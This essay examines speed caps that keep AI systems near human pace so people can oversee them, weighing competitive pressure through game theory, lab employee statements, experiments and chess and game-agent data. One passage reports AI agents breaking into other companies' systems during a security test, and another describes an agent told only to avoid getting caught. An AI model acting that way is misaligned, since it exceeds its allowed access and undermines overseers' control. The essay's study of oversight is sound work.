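# Speed Caps on AI and the Pressure of Faster Rivals in Commerce, Cyber Defence and War

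## What a speed cap on an AI limits

A speed cap is a deliberate limit on how fast an AI system thinks or acts. It is meant to keep the system at or near human pace, so that people can follow what it does and stop it. Companies, governments and armies mostly use AI in competition with others who use it too, and a cap on one side does not slow the other.

Suppose two wholesalers each use a purchasing agent, an AI system that carries out a job over many steps without new instructions for each one. At nine o'clock a supplier lists 10,000 surplus pumps at half price, and both agents find the listing within seconds. One agent places the order. The other sends a draft order to a purchasing manager, who opens it at twenty past nine, after the pumps have sold out. On another morning the listing is fraudulent. The manager recognises the seller's name and rejects the order, but the rival firm has already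 paid. Whether the slower firm can keep waiting for the manager's review depends on how often each of these cases happens and on what the review costs on days when nothing is wrong.

The case for waiting is based on human reaction time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) starts from a comparison with driving. A car travels some distance before its driver reacts and further while braking, and even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has had no time to press them. People likewise need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, and if events move fast enough, their choices stop affecting the outcome.

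Sandberg (2018) uses control theory in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. A controller that acts on old information overcorrects, as a beginner does when steering a boat, and control may fail suddenly once the system changes faster than the controller can track. Engineers can then speed up the controller or slow down the system, and a speed cap does the second. AI Impacts lists the first option among the objections to its own argument, saying that AI will also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. That seems right, but people must still decide what the automatic overseer should look for. Sandberg's example is the circuit breaker on a financial market, which stops the events its designers described beforehand and may let anything else through.

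### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond the human one could take. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

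A cap on speed does not limit how well an AI thinks or how many AIs can run. A system held to human pace could still have better ideas than any person, and a million such systems could still work in parallel.

The million slow systems would still take longer than one fast one on some tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, notes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Sandberg gives the general rule that extra processors can cut a task's time towards the length of its critical path but never below it. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding up *N* numbers takes about *N* steps on one processor but about log *N* steps on *N* processors,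 because different processors can add pairs of numbers at the same time. Calculating the paths of three bodies under gravity does not split up that way, since each position depends on the last.

A cap on the thinking speed of each copy sets a minimum time for any job with a long chain of steps that must be done in order, however many copies the owner runs. It hardly slows a job like sorting a million emails, which the copies can split among themselves.

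### Four things a cap could limit

The "speed" of an AI system can refer to several quantities. One is thinking speed, which is how fast a single running copy of a model reasons. It is usually measured in tokens per second, where a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. With a low enough cap on thinking speed, the purchasing manager could read the agent's reasoning as it appeared, but the agent could still slowly write a short program that places a thousand orders in one second.

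A limit on the action rate would stop that burst. The action rate is the number of steps with outside effect (orders, commands, messages) that a system takes in a given time. A limit of ten orders an hour, for example, still lets the agent think as fast as the hardware permits between orders.

Throughput is the total work that all running copies do. It can be huge even when each copy is slow, and a firm with a fixed allowance of throughput could use it for one very fast copy or many slow ones.

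Another speed cap is a mandatory delay before a consequential act. For example, any order above $50,000 might wait half an hour, during which a person can cancel it, while everything leading up to the order runs at full speed. The cautious wholesaler goes further, because its order waits until someone signs it, however long that takes.

The action rate and the delay probably matter most for stopping a harmful act in time, since the harm comes from the acts. Thinking speed matters more for following the system's reasoning, and for keeping it from working through fifty replies before its overseer has thought of one.

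None of these four limits restricts how fast companies develop new models. A laboratory could release a new model every month and still run them all at the pace of speech. AI Impacts treats the two kinds of speed in separate versions of its argument. In one, AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace, and in the other, new AI systems may arrive much faster than comparable technologies did. But where AI systems carry out the research that produces the next models, a cap on running speed would also slow development.

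### Proposals from 2018 to 2025

Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to give an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the breadth of human ability) the limits of a human mind. They proposed capping its operations per second at the brain's, which Bostrom had estimated at 10¹⁷ at most, and giving it a working memory of a few items. They also proposed artificial delays, with about 100 milliseconds to process a complex image and a decision time that follows Hick's law, a finding from psychology that the time to choose grows linearly with the entropy of the options. For *n* equally likely options the entropy is log₂ *n*, so going from two options to sixteen multiplies that part of the delay by four.

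They conceded that counting operations is not enough. Evolution may not have found the best algorithms, so a machine that performs fewer operations per second than a brain might still out-think its owner. It might also buy more computing power online.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, also aims for the human range but sets no speed limit. It proposes building systems that reason as people do, from parts that engineers understand. Such a system would succeed if it could replace a person inside any larger scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. A replacement that reasoned fifty times faster would arguably fail this test, but Conjecture does not draw that conclusion.

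Leong's *Slowed ASI* (artificial superintelligence) centres on slowness. Leong treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and number of agents, and suggests raising the quality while cutting the speed by at least as much. The system would run on a computing material, such as DNA or oscillating chemical reactions, that nobody could accelerate past some ceiling. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity. A reader objected that slowing down an ordinary computer would be easier. Leong agreed that this was possible in theory, but thought that a system on ordinary chips could escape more easily.

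The product formula is too simple because, as the internet search shows, ten agents do not make up for a tenfold loss of speed on a task that cannot be split among them. Leong suggested a useful experiment, in which a weaker, faster model tries to supervise a stronger, slower one, but reported no result.

The proposal with specific numbers comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on computation that would prevent AI "both from being too powerful and operating too quickly". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a system, enforced through law and hardware controls, and a duty to report from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s upwards. Very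 roughly, the ceiling corresponds to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the reporting threshold to 1,000.

Aguirre defines the capped quantity as the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a model running steadily, this roughly equals the computing speed of the whole cluster of chips.

### What 10²⁰ FLOP/s permits

Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training has adjusted) for each token. Each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Long inputs add to this, but not by enough to change the picture. The ceiling then allows

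10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second.

People speak about two and a half words, or 3.3 tokens, per second. At that pace, 500 million tokens per second is enough for about 150 million continuous streams of text.

The limit does not slow any one of those streams. A single copy of the model at 70 tokens per second uses 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and would have to run about seven million times faster to reach the limit on its own. To slow one copy to the pace of speech, a regulator would have to set the limit near 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is less than a thousandth of the computing speed of one H100, and the limit would then apply to ordinary phones and laptops.

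A compute-rate limit therefore limits throughput. This doesn't undermine Aguirre's main purpose, which is to prevent runaway superintelligence, and copies that feed one another's outputs would count together under his definition. But the limit does not give a human overseer time to react. His list of possible chip features includes a separate "speed limit" on how fast a given model may run, which comes closer to that aim.

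The critical path, meaning the steps that must run one after another, is mostly what limits the speed of one copy of an AI today. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates this limit for chips from a few years ago. A chip needs about 100 microseconds for one large matrix multiplication to use its capacity well. A model with 100 layers and two such multiplications per layer must do 200 of them in sequence for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds and gives 50 tokens per second. The hardware can serve many other users during those 20 milliseconds, so more computing power raises total throughput long before it shortens the wait for any one user.

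### How fast models run in 2026

Published speeds for leading models are still close to that estimate. Artificial Analysis, a firm that times commercial models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its highest reasoning setting at 54 tokens per second in one reading and 71 in another. The launch report *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode that runs at roughly two and a half times the standard speed.

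Smaller and more specialised models are much faster than this. In June 2026, *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a MEO Advisors ranking that draws on Artificial Analysis, listed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 and Inception's Mercury 2 at 1,075. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens together and then refines them, so it is less limited by having to produce tokens one after another. Mercury 2's speed is uncertain, because in March AI := Driven (2026) reported an independent measurement of about 655, while the company's own figure was 1,009.

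| | Tokens per second | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing fast | 1.3 | 1 |
| Person talking | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Person reading silently | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard mode | 53 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 54–71 | 41–53 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | about 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 167 |
| Mercury 2 | 655–1,075 | 490–810 |

The human rates are rough averages, and the model speeds assume three-quarters of a word per token. On these figures, a cap at the pace of speech would slow the leading models by a factor of 16 to 21, and a cap at reading pace by 10 to 13. Either would be a serious handicap, but far smaller than the factor of ten million that comes from comparing a processor's clock rate with a neuron's firing rate. That comparison ignores how many clock cycles one token takes.

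How long a job takes depends on the number of tokens and steps as well as on tokens per second. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes so much reasoning that its answer begins only after 214 seconds, and Artificial Analysis puts its average at 19.2 minutes per test task. OpenAI estimates, from simulations on a test of computer use, that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor. A model can finish sooner by taking fewer steps, even if each step is no faster. A cap on actions also leaves time for a lot of reasoning. At 71 tokens per second, an agent allowed one order an hour can produce about 190,000 words of reasoning between orders.

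### Three views

People disagree about what happens to the wholesaler that waits. One view is that a party that caps only its own systems will lose ground to faster rivals until it lifts the cap or leaves the field. Another is that a slower system can still compete, because speed decides fewer contests than it seems to, and narrow automatic rules that people set in advance can handle many of the moments when speed does decide the outcome. A third is that a cap can last only if it binds every relevant party, through law, market rules or a treaty.

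## The case that a cap kept by one party alone will not last

Two groups think that a lone cap will not last, but they draw opposite lessons. The first group regrets the pressure from faster rivals and wants to relieve it. It includes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many of the laboratory employees who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The second group, who write about defence, think that a defender facing fast attackers should not have a cap in the first place. None of them writes about speed caps specifically. Hendrycks writes about human oversight in general, the laboratory employees about how fast companies develop new models, and the defence writers about human approval. Their reasoning also applies wherever an owner of AI gives up speed for control and a rival does not.

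Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the most general version of the argument. Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions can also hold outside biology. Firms differ in how much human review they require, they keep and copy whatever seems to work, and the more successful ones grow. If review slows a firm down and speed wins business, review will become rarer even if no manager decides against it. A firm whose manager refuses on principle to lift the cap will lose market share each year.

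Hendrycks also compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has more options and so tends to do better. The same holds for speed. An uncapped agent can still wait for a person when waiting is worthwhile, and it can also act faster than a cap would allow when speed is worthwhile. In theory, then, its owner can never do worse than the owner of a capped agent. This assumes that the owner judges well when to wait, but the reason for a cap is that events may leave the owner no time to judge.

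### Customers, attackers and emergencies

The most obvious threat to a cap kept by one party is that its customers will leave. A buyer who gets a firm quote in five seconds from one wholesaler and in half an hour from another will often have placed the order before the second quote arrives. Habit and lock-in slow this down, but perhaps not for ever. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft's monopoly protected, since some websites required it and users could not remove it. People still stopped using it as it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. The example is an imperfect comparison because Internet Explorer was slow without being any safer, and customers might be more patient with a supplier whose slowness protects them.

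A closer parallel is Anthropic, a supplier that kept a limit on principle. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to provide its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The comparison is limited because Anthropic's limit concerned uses rather than speed, and few customers have the Pentagon's power. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also urged their companies to resist, so a rival's staff can make it harder for the rival to take the supplier's place.

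Attackers can exploit a cap much faster than customers can leave over it. A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, uses the OODA loop to describe the problem. In this military model of decisions, a person or system observes, orients, decides and acts. AI can make observing and orienting almost instant, but as long as a person decides, the whole loop runs at human speed. An adversary who lets a machine decide will complete many loops in the same time. For example, a company's tool might find a flaw in its software, write a repair and send it to an engineer for approval. If the attacker's system can find and exploit the same flaw in minutes, the company may lose because it waited for approval. In the essay's words, human review in such a setting "can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

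Attackers can also plan around a fixed delay. If every defensive action waits half an hour for a possible veto, an intruder who needs twenty minutes can finish before the defence acts. Attackers can also set off false alarms to lengthen the reviewer's queue.

The Cipher Brief essay's second argument is that a reviewer who repeats the AI's work gives up most of the speed, while one who doesn't may catch very little. The essay concedes that some reviewers catch real errors, including obvious ones, but describes these errors as increasingly rare. If that is right, a cap helps less as AI improves and does more harm as attackers get faster. This seems to me the most worrying part of the case for anyone who favours caps, but it is only about how often errors happen. A system that errs less often may also control more, so that each error does more harm.

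The essay's conclusion is narrow. It leaves people in charge of planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel, and it starts with cyber defence because a failure there usually compromises a network rather than destroying a building.

A party can also gradually weaken its own cap by making exceptions. Few organisations would adopt a cap without an override for emergencies. The wholesaler might let its agent order without review during a shortage, for example. Whoever uses the override sees the benefit at once, whereas the harm is rare and comes later.

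Suppose that one order in 1,000 is harmful and costs $200,000, and that skipping review saves $100 per order. Review is worth keeping because it prevents an expected loss of $200 per order. But if a firm skips review for 50 orders a month, it will place 600 unreviewed orders in a year, and the chance that none is harmful is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. More than half of the firms that do this will therefore save $60,000 and see nothing go wrong, and their managers will find it hard to explain why they should go back to reviewing every order.

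What counts as an emergency also depends on how fast rivals are. If they answer customers in seconds, an ordinary busy afternoon can start to look like an emergency.

Hendrycks tells a similar hypothetical story, in which overseers check an AI's output carefully at first, go months or years without needing to correct it, and then drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". The Cipher Brief essay describes a historical example. Soldiers once aimed every weapon themselves, then marked targets for laser-guided bombs, then only typed in coordinates for GPS-guided ones. Each step was small, and nobody had to decide to hand over the whole process. But in making these changes, the armies were not suspending a rule they had promised to keep.

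### A game with two parties

A small game, invented here for illustration, helps to separate the situations in which a lone cap fails from those in which it lasts. Two parties each decide whether to cap their AI systems. If both cap, each gets 0. Each uncapped party causes accidents that cost both parties *h* on average. A party that is faster than a capped rival gains *g*, and a party that is slower than an uncapped rival loses *l*. When both are uncapped, neither is ahead, so they only bear the accidents. The payoffs to one party are:

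| | Rival capped | Rival uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| **Capped** | 0 | −*l* − *h* |
| **Uncapped** | *g* − *h* | −2*h* |

If the rival is capped, a party gains by removing its own cap when *g* is greater than *h*. If the rival is uncapped, the party gains by removing its cap when −2*h* is greater than −*l* − *h*, that is, when *l* is greater than *h*. Accidents caused by the rival do not affect this comparison, because the party suffers them whether or not it removes its cap.

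| *g* | *l* | *h* | Only this party uncapped | Only this party capped | Both uncapped | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 | −13 | −6 | Uncap, whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | −1 | −13 | −6 | Do what the rival does |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −5 | −6 | Cap, whatever the rival does |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 | −5 | −6 | Do the opposite of the rival |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Uncapping raises a party's payoff from 0 to 7 if the rival is capped, and from −13 to −6 if the rival is not. Both therefore uncap and get −6, although both would have got 0 if they had stayed capped. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the AI race in the same way, as one in which taking part may serve each competitor's short-term interest but leaves everyone worse off.

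With *g* = 2 the situation is an assurance game. Neither party wants to be the only fast one, since the harm from accidents outweighs the benefit of the lead, but being the only slow one is a disaster. Each will cap if it is sure enough that the other will. If *p* is the probability that the rival caps, capping is better when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 7, so *p* has to exceed 7/8. More rivals raise the confidence required. If a single fast rival is enough to inflict the loss and each rival decides independently, a party with ten rivals would have to be about 98.7% confident that each will cap.

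When *h* exceeds both *g* and *l*, a lone cap is rational without any treaty or trust. The capped party ends up behind its rival, at −5 against −1, but uncapping would leave it worse off, at −6. A lone cap can also last in the bottom row, but there it lasts because one party races ahead and the other does better by accepting second place than by adding a second source of accidents.

A party deciding whether to keep its cap weighs the gain from uncapping against only the harm that falls on itself. In the assurance game, suppose an uncapped firm bears a third of the harm it causes and its rival or the public bears the rest. The firm then weighs a gain of 2 against a harm of 1 and uncaps, even if it is certain that its rival is capped. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends legal liability for AI developers partly because it makes them pay for harm that others would otherwise bear.

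For a defender, only the column with the uncapped rival applies, because criminals and hostile states will not cap themselves in return. The defender has to compare *l* with *h*, and trust among honest firms does not change that comparison. The game leaves out repeated play, which can make cooperation easier, and secret defection, which can make it harder.

### What laboratory staff say about slowing alone

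The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that its signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. The blogger thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

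The letter describes pressure not to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* turned this into the stronger claim that no single laboratory can bear the losses from slowing down alone. A company under that pressure could still slow down and accept the losses.

Some signatories hold the stronger view. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, in a statement collected by thezvi, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatories' public comments, includes one from Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, who wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." In another, Dylan Moore of OpenAI said he wanted the United States to avoid slowing down while its competitors advance, and thought that any useful delay would need international enforcement.

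Jeff Klingner of Google sounded more hopeful. He thought coordination becomes possible once people in the various laboratories, and in China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. The letter's wording fits two kinds of game. Klingner describes something close to an assurance problem, in which the parties lack confidence about one another. Moore's demand for enforcement better fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a party gains by defecting even when it trusts its rival completely.

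These people know the pressure first-hand, but their testimony is about developing new models, where a slower company may fall further behind with every generation. A company that runs its finished models slowly can go on improving them. The signatories are also a small, self-selected group. By one count that thezvi quotes, they made up about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and only 70 of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy left a public comment. It is also convenient for employees of a racing company to believe that stopping alone would be futile.

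Their own employers have since slowed down alone to some extent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had to pause model training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems during a cyber security test, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. In the game, an incident like this raises the company's estimate of *h*, and for a while *h* may exceed what the company stands to lose. But Fortune added that both companies were reportedly working on new, more powerful models at the same time. The pauses also followed specific accidents, whereas a permanent cap would have to last through long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

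### An experiment on racing

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do when a rival can overtake them, which statements by employees do not show. Paid volunteers played online in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average.

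Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a "setback", which wiped out that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

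The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The results did not support two predictions the researchers had made before collecting data: that people would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and that a participant's taste for gambling would predict Unsafe choices.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. In the researchers' simpler models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one fast party leads the others to speed up.

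The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, those who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, but this association was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates are in the opposite direction. All these findings are exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as causal.

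The payoffs explain much of the behaviour. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect far less, about 27 each at a maximum risk of 60% and about 7 at 90%. But a player needs only one Unsafe round to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that one round carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. At a maximum risk of 10% there is hardly a dilemma, since two players who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

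The experiment therefore shows that people often take risks when being half a step ahead wins a prize worth many times a round's payoff, but not how often real contests are like that. It also concerns the development of a technology, where a race may have a finishing line. A company that runs a finished system competes in thousands of small contests and can lose many of them. The harm in the experiment fell only on the player who took the risk, unlike *h* in the game above. The temptation to be unsafe is presumably greater when part of the harm falls on others.

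### How much speed has to be worth

The argument that a lone cap will not last depends on speed bringing a large relative advantage, which its supporters mostly assume. Hendrycks assumes a computer is a million times faster than a brain, which would give an AI the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second of a negotiation. A capped system would be hopeless against such a rival in almost any contest. But today's leading models are only about twenty times faster than speech, so if the cap is set at the pace of speech, the uncapped side gets about 20 seconds of thinking for each second the capped side has. That lead is enough to win the surplus pumps, but it need not decide a contract that the buyer will take a week to award.

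Selection also does not favour speed as such. Hendrycks himself lists accuracy, efficiency and adaptability among the traits that make an AI agent spread. A slow agent that avoids serious mistakes could be fitter than a fast one, depending on how much damage the mistakes do and who suffers it. The Cipher Brief essay makes the more careful claim that speed is becoming decisive for a specific class of decisions.

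Suppose review saves the cautious wholesaler $120,000 a year in fraudulent and mistaken orders, while being faster than a capped rival would win it bargains worth $100,000 a year. It should keep its cap as long as its rivals are capped too. If they uncap, it loses the bargains and may also lose regular customers who want instant answers. If those customers are worth another $300,000 a year, being slow loses it $400,000 a year, which is more than review saves, so it has to drop the cap. If the customers stay, it loses only $100,000 a year and can keep the cap indefinitely, whatever its rivals do.

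## The case that a slower system can hold its own

A capped party might make up for lost speed by running more copies in parallel, making better decisions, adding a layer of fast, fixed rules beneath its slow deliberation, or choosing work whose pace the outside world sets.

### More copies in parallel

A cap on thinking speed leaves a firm free to split a job among 1,000 copies. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the gain. Let *s* be the serial share, the fraction of the work that must happen in order, and let *n* be the number of copies. Then

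speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If one copy needs a day for the whole job and a share *s* of the work is serial, that part still takes *s* of a day, and the copies split the rest. With 1,000 copies and a serial share of 20%, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.0008), or about 5. Adding more copies barely helps, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*, which is 5 in this case. With a serial share of 1%, the speed-up from 1,000 copies is about 91.

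The table shows how many times faster the capped firm gets by adding copies. If its rival runs a single copy that thinks 50 times faster, the capped firm needs a speedup above 50 to win.

| Serial share | 50 slow copies | 1,000 slow copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 34 | 91 |
| 2% | 25 | 48 |
| 5% | 14 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The thousand copies win only if the serial share of the work is below about 1.9%. Against a rival 20 times faster, roughly the speed gap between today's leading models and human speech, the threshold rises to 4.9%.

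Fifty copies running at a fiftieth of the speed do as much total work as one fast copy, so at best they match it. To win, the capped firm has to use more computing power than its rival. If both firms run 1,000 copies, the rival keeps its whole 50-fold lead.

Chess programs give an idea of the serial share in a task that programmers have worked hard to split up. In *Stockfish 8*, a forum discussion of the chess engine of that name, Laskos reported speed-ups of 1.91 with two threads (streams of calculation that run at the same time) and 3.52 with four. Both figures fit a serial share of about 4.5%, which would limit the speed-up to about 22 however many threads the engine used. Another forum member calculated that going from 32 threads to 64 would raise the speed-up only from 13.4 to 16.7.

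Uski's *SMP SF Formula* quotes older tests of the chess engine Stockfish that compare extra threads with extra time. The results are in Elo points, which measure playing strength. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. Eight threads beat one thread by 179 points. One thread with eight times as much time beat the same opponent by 218 points, so the extra threads gave about 82% of the Elo gain from the extra time.

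That is a good result, but language models would probably do worse. Stockfish's threads share a memory where each can look up positions that another has already examined. Capped copies of a language model planning a negotiation together would have to read one another's messages, and the cap would slow that reading too.

Parallel copies also undermine the reason for having a cap. A thousand copies reasoning at the pace of speech produce 2,500 words per second, and keeping up would take about 600 people reading silently. The owner could have another AI summarise the output, but then people would be overseeing the summary. The cap would still slow long chains of reasoning, but nobody would follow most of what the copies did.

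### Better decisions

A capped firm might also win by making better decisions. Because its speed is already limited, it loses little by using a very large, slow model, whereas a rival in a hurry may prefer a smaller one. Chess engines are also a useful comparison, because their programmers can measure exactly how much stronger an engine plays with more time per move.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine rated 1,658 when it chooses moves without looking ahead and 3,251 when it makes 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, so the engine limited to 10,000 searches should still score about 31% against the same engine with 100,000.

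The engine's developers also trained a much smaller version to imitate the full one. The small version is rated 2,873 with 100,000 searches, and the full engine is rated about 240 points higher with 10,000. The full engine should therefore score around 80% against an opponent that searches ten times as much. Its handicap in time is less than tenfold, because the small network completes each search more quickly, but its higher quality still makes up for a good deal of speed.

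Extra thinking time also brings diminishing returns in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested the engine Obscuro against itself at different speeds, in six matches of 10,000 games each. Doubling its time from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second per move gave it 56.4% of the points. Doubling from two seconds to four gave it 52.3%. If the rating differences add up across the matches, an engine with a sixteenth of a second per move would score about 23% against one with 64 times as long.

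A longer historical comparison is less favourable to the slower side. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) looked at chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. At that rate, a program with one-fiftieth of its opponent's computing power would be rated about 411 points lower and could expect 9% of the score. This probably overstates the effect of speed, because the programs also improved in other ways over those decades.

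A wholesaler could perhaps stay in business with between 9% and 23% of the bargains, but a defender that stopped only that share of intrusions would soon lose its network. The capped party also can't count on being better, since its rival may buy the same model and run it without a cap.

### When the world does not wait

The chess results are limited in an important way, because the board stays still while a player thinks. Leong, who proposed running a superintelligence on a slow computing material, also tried slowing down an agent in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time.

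Leong used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with software that turns the state of the game into text. The model reads a summary, reasons about it and returns a queue of actions, such as training a worker or building a gateway. The queue keeps running while the model prepares its next reply. Replies took 6.15 seconds on average, and Leong added a delay to each one without changing the model.

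The same model had won 11 of 20 games against the fifth level of the built-in opponent when the game paused for every reply. In real time it won none at that level, even before Leong slowed it down, so Leong ran the experiment at the easiest level and played ten games at each delay.

| Time per reply | 6 s | 12 s | 18 s | 25 s | 31 s | 37 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

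The model performed almost as well at a third of its normal speed, but at a sixth it lost every game. Ten games are too few to tell 9 wins from 7, though the overall decline is clear. The agent lost to a simple rule-based program whose main advantage was reacting immediately.

Leong thought that the slowed model made the correct decision at every step, but too late. The published log makes this doubtful. Nearly 14 minutes into one game, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals and an army of worker units, and it described the game as being at an early stage. A stronger player might have coped better with the same delay.

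A commenter on the experiment objected more generally that the model had never learned to play slowly, so its results understate what a slow player could do. Instead of controlling each unit closely, as a fast player would, a slow player should probably invest in its economy and in automated base defences, which shoot without waiting for orders. The commenter suggested training agents from scratch at many different speeds on a much simpler game. Leong replied that future reasoning models might detect that they were too slow and change strategy without special training.

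In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play versions of Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. Each game moved on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action. They varied this number from 400 down to 50, which has the same effect as making the agent eight times slower.

During training, they let the agent see what had changed while it was still reasoning, and they gradually raised the time pressure. For comparison, they trained the same model on versions of the games that waited for it. At the highest time pressure in Snake, the comparison agent earned 0.02 of the possible reward and the agent trained in real time earned 0.85. On a variant of Snake that neither had practised, the scores were 0.01 and 0.60.

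The commenter was largely right that a slow agent can do far better with practice, but being slow still hurts its results. On an unfamiliar Frogger task, the agent trained in real time won 95% of games at the lowest pressure and 69% at the highest. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment used one small model and two simple games. It also had no opponent. A competitor or an intruder can wait to act until the agent is busy thinking, which the cars in Frogger don't do.

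### Fixed fast rules

The automated defences in StarCraft follow a fixed fast rule, a narrow response that people set in advance and that runs at machine speed without general reasoning. Warships have similar defences called close-in weapon systems, which are guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

The wholesaler could write a rule to buy pumps at once if the seller is on an approved list, the price is at least 40% below normal and the order costs less than $20,000. If the half-price pumps meet those conditions, the firm gets them at nine o'clock. A fraudulent listing from an unknown seller goes to the manager, who can take twenty minutes over it. The AI can help write and revise such rules, as long as a person has time to check each new version before it runs.

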